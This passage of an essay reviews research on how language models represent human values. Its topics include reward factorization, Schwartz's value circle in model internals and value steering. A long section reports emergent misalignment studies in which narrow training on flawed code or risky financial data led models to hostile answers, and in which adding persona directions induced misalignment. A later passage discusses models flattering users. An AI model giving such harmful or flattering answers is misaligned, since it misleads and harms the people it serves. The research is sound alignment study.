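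*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) gives the most specific estimate of the number of components. The researchers used a formula much like Bose's and found little gain beyond six components when each new person answered 40 questions. But their method needs many people to judge the same pair of answers, and people in the dataset had judged different pairs. The researchers therefore had language models play the participants and supply about 50 choices for each question, so the six components may partly reflect how language models simulate people.

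The components carried over to real people to some extent. Shenfeld and colleagues built a set of components from 84 simulated users, each with two tastes, such as a liking for formal or for concise answers. They asked 28 volunteers to choose between pairs of answers. After 15 choices, the volunteers preferred the personalised answers to those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points.

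Other methods give very different numbers. *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses 15 named components, such as acidity and sweetness for wine, or clarity and emotional resonance for chatbot answers. They account for a much larger share of the variation for wines than for chatbot answers. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) breaks a reward model into features numbered past 60,000. Feature 60427, for example, responds to privacy, respect and responsible communication. Because the number depends on the method, neither six nor 60,000 should be taken as a count of human values.

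Even when two researchers agree on the number of components, they can disagree about what the components are. Suppose Anna's score for an answer is 3 × brevity + 1 × warmth. We could replace these components with their sum and their difference, and write her score as

2 × (brevity + warmth) + 1 × (brevity − warmth).

The two formulas agree on the score of every answer, so we couldn't learn which is right from any choice Anna makes. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that their components have this ambiguity. They add a penalty on large weights, which keeps the training stable but doesn't show which components exist in Anna's mind.

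### The values everyone shares

Personal weights capture how people differ, and a value that everyone holds equally can disappear into the background. Suppose Anna, Tom and the man who bought Tom's car all score answers by the same rule:

3 × honesty + 2 × kindness + 1 × brevity.

They care about three things, but one component is enough to predict all their choices, because their scores are identical. If Tom gives honesty a weight of 1 instead of 3, the program needs a second component to describe him. The program still can't separate kindness from brevity, since nobody disagrees about them. A hundred values that everybody weighted alike would also look like one. Twin studies can't detect a love of children that all parents share equally for the same reason.

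Luo and colleagues pool the raters, so the components they find describe how answers vary rather than how people differ. Their derivation also assumes that the average difference between chosen and rejected answers is zero, which researchers can arrange by subtracting the average. But a universal preference would show up in that average. If people nearly always choose the more polite answer, subtracting the average removes most of that preference and leaves the variation around it. The method can then identify politeness as a dimension but not which end people prefer, and Luo and colleagues have to consider both directions for each component.

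Some values also rarely come up in these comparisons. For example, a choice between two chatbots' explanations of how to bake bread doesn't show how much someone values loyalty to a friend. The resulting dimensions mostly concern style, such as humour, formality and length. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) looks for broader reasons behind 18,319 choices between chatbot answers, using a language model to generate a possible reason for each, such as that the person "likes concise responses". This gives the dimensions readable names, but the reasons are guesses, and someone may have picked a shorter answer because it was kinder.

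### Seeing likeness as people do

A machine can also generalise from one judgement to others by identifying similar actions. Suppose it learns that people rate reading a friend's diary at −8 and treats reading her private messages as a very similar act. It can then predict a rating close to −8 for reading the messages without trying it. A machine that grouped actions by their wording might wrongly predict the same rating for reading a friend a story.

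In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) collected people's value judgements of short descriptions of actions, and asked people and several language models how similar the actions were. They then trained agents that repeatedly chose an action and received a reward based on those value judgements. Agents whose measure of similarity was closer to people's explored more safely and generalised better. The result held for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness.

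This supports building machines that see situations roughly as people do, and it gives one practical reason to do so before a machine starts experimenting. But Wynn and colleagues trained their agents on each set of values separately. An agent that had learned about one dishonest act could predict judgements of another, but this doesn't show that it could use what people think is honest to predict what they think is fair. To do that, the machine would need to represent how the values are related.

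### Schwartz's circle inside a language model

Language models do represent some of those relations. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) describes a search for Schwartz's circle, in which compatible values are neighbours and conflicting ones lie opposite each other. For each of Schwartz's ten basic values, the researchers identified a direction in the model's internal numbers, keeping only the part shared by unprompted and requested expressions of that value. They projected the ten directions onto two dimensions, which accounted for 72.5% of the variation. Ten unrelated directions of equal length would spread their variation evenly over nine dimensions, so any two would account for about 22%. The directions also formed clusters that resembled Schwartz's groups.

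The match isn't complete. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) also reports that values in the same group have similar directions. But it finds that security and self-direction have similar directions too, although Schwartz places them on opposing sides. This may be because people often write about the two together. An argument over seat belts, for example, is likely to mention both safety and the freedom to choose.

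A stricter test is to strengthen one value in a model and see whether the others change as they would in people. Researchers do this by steering the model, either with instructions or by adding a direction to its internal numbers. *Value Portrait* (2025) reports that steering GPT-4o towards power raised its score for achievement, a neighbouring value in Schwartz's circle, by 0.49 and lowered its score for universalism, an opposing value, by 1.10. Several other pairs also behaved as the circle predicts.

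*VALUEFLOW* (2026) steered models towards two conflicting values at once and found that one often dominated the other. Conformity, for example, tended to suppress hedonism. If the two were simply opposite ends of one scale, steering equally towards both should leave the model about where it started.

Steering can also change values that have no special connection with the target. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) measures this with

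net effect = (how often the target value gains emphasis) − (how often other values gain emphasis).

If steering a model towards loyalty makes its answers emphasise loyalty more in 80% of comparisons, but also makes them emphasise fairness, kindness and ambition more in 75%, the effect specific to loyalty is only 5 percentage points. The model has mostly become more inclined to talk about values in general. *Steering Geometry* (2026) makes a related point about tests of the circle. Its design covers all 380 ordered pairs of 20 different values, but some values have a strong effect on everything and others are easy to improve whatever the researchers do. Researchers who don't allow for both could mistake these general effects for a close relationship between two values.

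Models also lack a stable order of priorities. In *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025), several models, including GPT-4o, chose tradition over conformity 70% of the time and conformity over stimulation 80% of the time. If each value had a fixed score in the Bradley–Terry formula, we could multiply the odds:

(70/30) × (80/20) ≈ 9.3.

The models should then have chosen tradition over stimulation about 90% of the time, but they did so only half the time. The researchers concluded that the models were responding to cues in each dilemma. A machine could therefore identify which values tend to conflict and still be a poor guide to which should take priority.

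People may be inconsistent in the same way, so it would help to give people and models the same task. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) proposes having both sort identical statements by priority, with a limited number of places for each rank so that nobody can put everything at the top. But moving some values up then forces others down, which creates part of the opposition that the researchers want to measure. Subtracting each person's average rating has a similar effect in studies of Schwartz's circle.

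The models learned from people's writing, so they don't give us independent evidence about why people's values form a circle. That writing often describes ambitious people neglecting their friends and rebels annoying traditionalists. A model can learn this pattern whether it comes from our drives, from practical conflicts between goals or from the way we talk. The results do show that text contains enough information to reconstruct much of the pattern. This makes Millidge's idea that people learn many of their values through language more plausible, though children also learn in other ways and read far less than a model does.

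### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then began giving harmful or hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. This effect, which they called emergent misalignment, is evidence that values are linked inside language models.

According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. When they trained a model on the same faulty code but presented it as material for a security course, the broad effect largely disappeared. The effect therefore depended partly on the apparent reason for writing the code, not only on learning to write bad code.

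The effect also occurs with training data other than code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes training Meta's Llama 3.3 on risky financial data. The model's rate of misaligned answers on unrelated questions rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then steered the model towards honesty, using a direction they had taken from it before this training.

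| Model | Honesty | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the bad training | 56.3% | 0% |
| After the bad training | 46.2% | 40.7% |
| Steered towards honesty, first method | 79.4% | 24.2% |
| Steered towards honesty, second method | 74.6% | 20.8% |

Steering the model to be more honest also made it less harmful, so the two traits are connected in the model. But steering raised its honesty well above the original level and removed only about half of the misaligned answers, so dishonesty can't have been the whole problem. At best, this partly supports the hope that a machine taught one good value will acquire the rest without being taught them.

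Researchers disagree about why a narrow fault spreads. It may be a by-product of training, which changes many internal connections at once. Some of the connections that help the model write bad code may also affect how it answers questions about marriage or politics. Alternatively, the model may infer from its training examples what kind of author it is supposed to imitate.

The second explanation accounts for the security course. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model initially gives 1 to 99 odds that the author is malicious, and that a malicious author hides a flaw in 90% of programs while an ordinary one leaves a flaw in 10%. Each flawed program multiplies the odds by 9, so after three the odds are 729 to 99, or about an 88% chance that the author is malicious. But if a teacher has asked for flawed programs, the odds stay at 1 to 99, because malicious and ordinary authors would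 both supply them. Training a language model to predict what authors write next could produce something similar, even if the model never does this calculation explicitly.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests the two explanations on Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. The researchers found a small set of internal directions, present before the bad training, that seemed to represent the character the model was playing. When they removed these directions from the model's activity throughout the bad training, the rate of misaligned answers was 0% instead of 27.7%. When they added the directions to a model that had never had the bad training, the rate rose with the strength of the addition, to as much as 45.4%.

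They also blocked the training updates that pointed in these directions, without changing the model's activity, and this made no difference. The result fits better with a model that already contained a bad character and learned to use it. If the problem were only what misplaced updates left behind, blocking those updates should have helped. This evidence comes from one fairly small model, though, so other models could work differently.

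Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found signs that the damage from bad training depends on what the model was like before. A model's internal response to a question before the bad training helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The bad training also changed the model's internal response to unrelated questions in much the same way as its response to the training examples, but it affected some questions far more than others.

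This unevenness counts against the idea of a single internal switch between good and evil. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that different kinds of narrow training can make models misaligned in different ways, and that a single overall percentage of misaligned answers hides these differences. The percentage also changes when researchers use a different judge or threshold for the same answers, and it may count a model that has only become less competent as misaligned. The paper therefore measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and compares each harmful training set with a matching harmless one. It describes the reason for the spread as still contested.

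All three models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, or closely resemble models that do, even where the studies are from 2026. This work requires adjusting a model's internals, which companies seldom let outsiders do with their newest systems.

### Linked values or a familiar character

When researchers adjust a few directions in these experiments, honesty and harmlessness change together, which is good evidence that the two share a mechanism inside the model.

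The same mechanism need not exist in people. Tom committed a fraud but has stood by Anna for years, and he may love his family and return his neighbours' tools. A language model trained on thousands of frauds like his might start giving cruel answers to lonely people, because it would be imitating the sort of person who commits fraud in the texts it has read. Villains in stories are often dishonest, disloyal and unkind all at once, since an author who wants readers to dislike a character has little reason to make him a devoted friend. The model could learn to associate these traits even if the motives behind them were entirely separate in real people.

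Real people's vices might also go together to some extent, so the stereotype may be partly true. Even then, the correlation could come from many overlapping causes rather than a single mechanism. The experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because the model learned from descriptions of behaviour, not from the motives behind it. They directly show how human writing groups virtues and vices into characters.

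That may still be useful to developers. If the model contains a reasonably good character with many virtues, they might be able to call on it without teaching each virtue separately. The risk is that the character comes from a stereotype. It could be honest, fair and polite in ordinary conversations but have no settled view about whether Anna should inform on Tom, because some good characters in stories inform and others refuse to.

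### Values without drives

Heylighen suggests that a language model might have human values because authors usually write what their readers will find morally acceptable, and the model learns to continue texts in the same way. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", it is far more likely to continue with "evil" than with "a type of motor sport". So it selects answers by human standards without anyone writing those standards down as rules.

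Heylighen, however, thinks the model has only "acquired preferences". An animal has to find food and avoid injury to survive, and its values grew out of that need. A language model doesn't maintain itself. If the electricity fails, it stops and makes no attempt to get the power back. Heylighen therefore sees no reason for it to want to survive or to dominate anyone. He instead expects it to please its users too much, because developers select models for being useful. Training the reward model on people's choices between answers could cause this. If people often choose the answer that flatters them, flattery gets a higher score.

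Heylighen also rejects the orthogonality thesis for language models. This thesis holds that intelligence and values are independent, so an intelligent system could in principle have any goal. Heylighen replies that a language model learns its knowledge and values together from the same texts, and that its values help it pick out what is relevant. He argues that a model asked to increase paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

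The experiments support part of this account. The Llama model gave no misaligned answers before its bad training, so its defaults were good on those questions. Schwartz's circle appears in systems with no hunger, fear or children, so a machine can acquire much of the structure of human values without the drives that may have produced it. The models' inconsistent priorities also fit Heylighen's argument that language models have many values that depend on context and no single score for every outcome. A model that prefers tradition to conformity and conformity to stimulation, but can't choose between tradition and stimulation, is hard to describe with a single score.

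His case against orthogonality is weaker. Human writing contains murderers, swindlers and tyrants as well as people who condemn them, and a model has to learn how they talk to predict crime novels and court reports. The persona experiment suggests that this knowledge stays available. Adding a few directions made a model with no bad training give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. If knowledge and values were inseparable, such a large change in values should have badly damaged the model's knowledge. That figure may partly reflect a loss of competence, but a single direction partly restored good behaviour in the model trained on financial data, which would be surprising if the training had simply damaged the model.

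A system that acts out a character's plans could do as much damage as one with plans of its own. People who follow harmful financial advice can lose money whether or not the adviser had a motive. Heylighen could still answer that a model playing a villain wants nothing for itself. These experiments don't refute that part of his claim, because none of them shows a drive to survive or to gain power.

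The missing drives may even make the problem worse. Heylighen says that an organism's bodily system of selectors gives its values a persistence that acquired preferences lack. The bad training fits this description, since examples from one narrow subject changed how the models treated people in general. A mother's care for her baby, by contrast, could survive months of writing faulty code for a dishonest employer.
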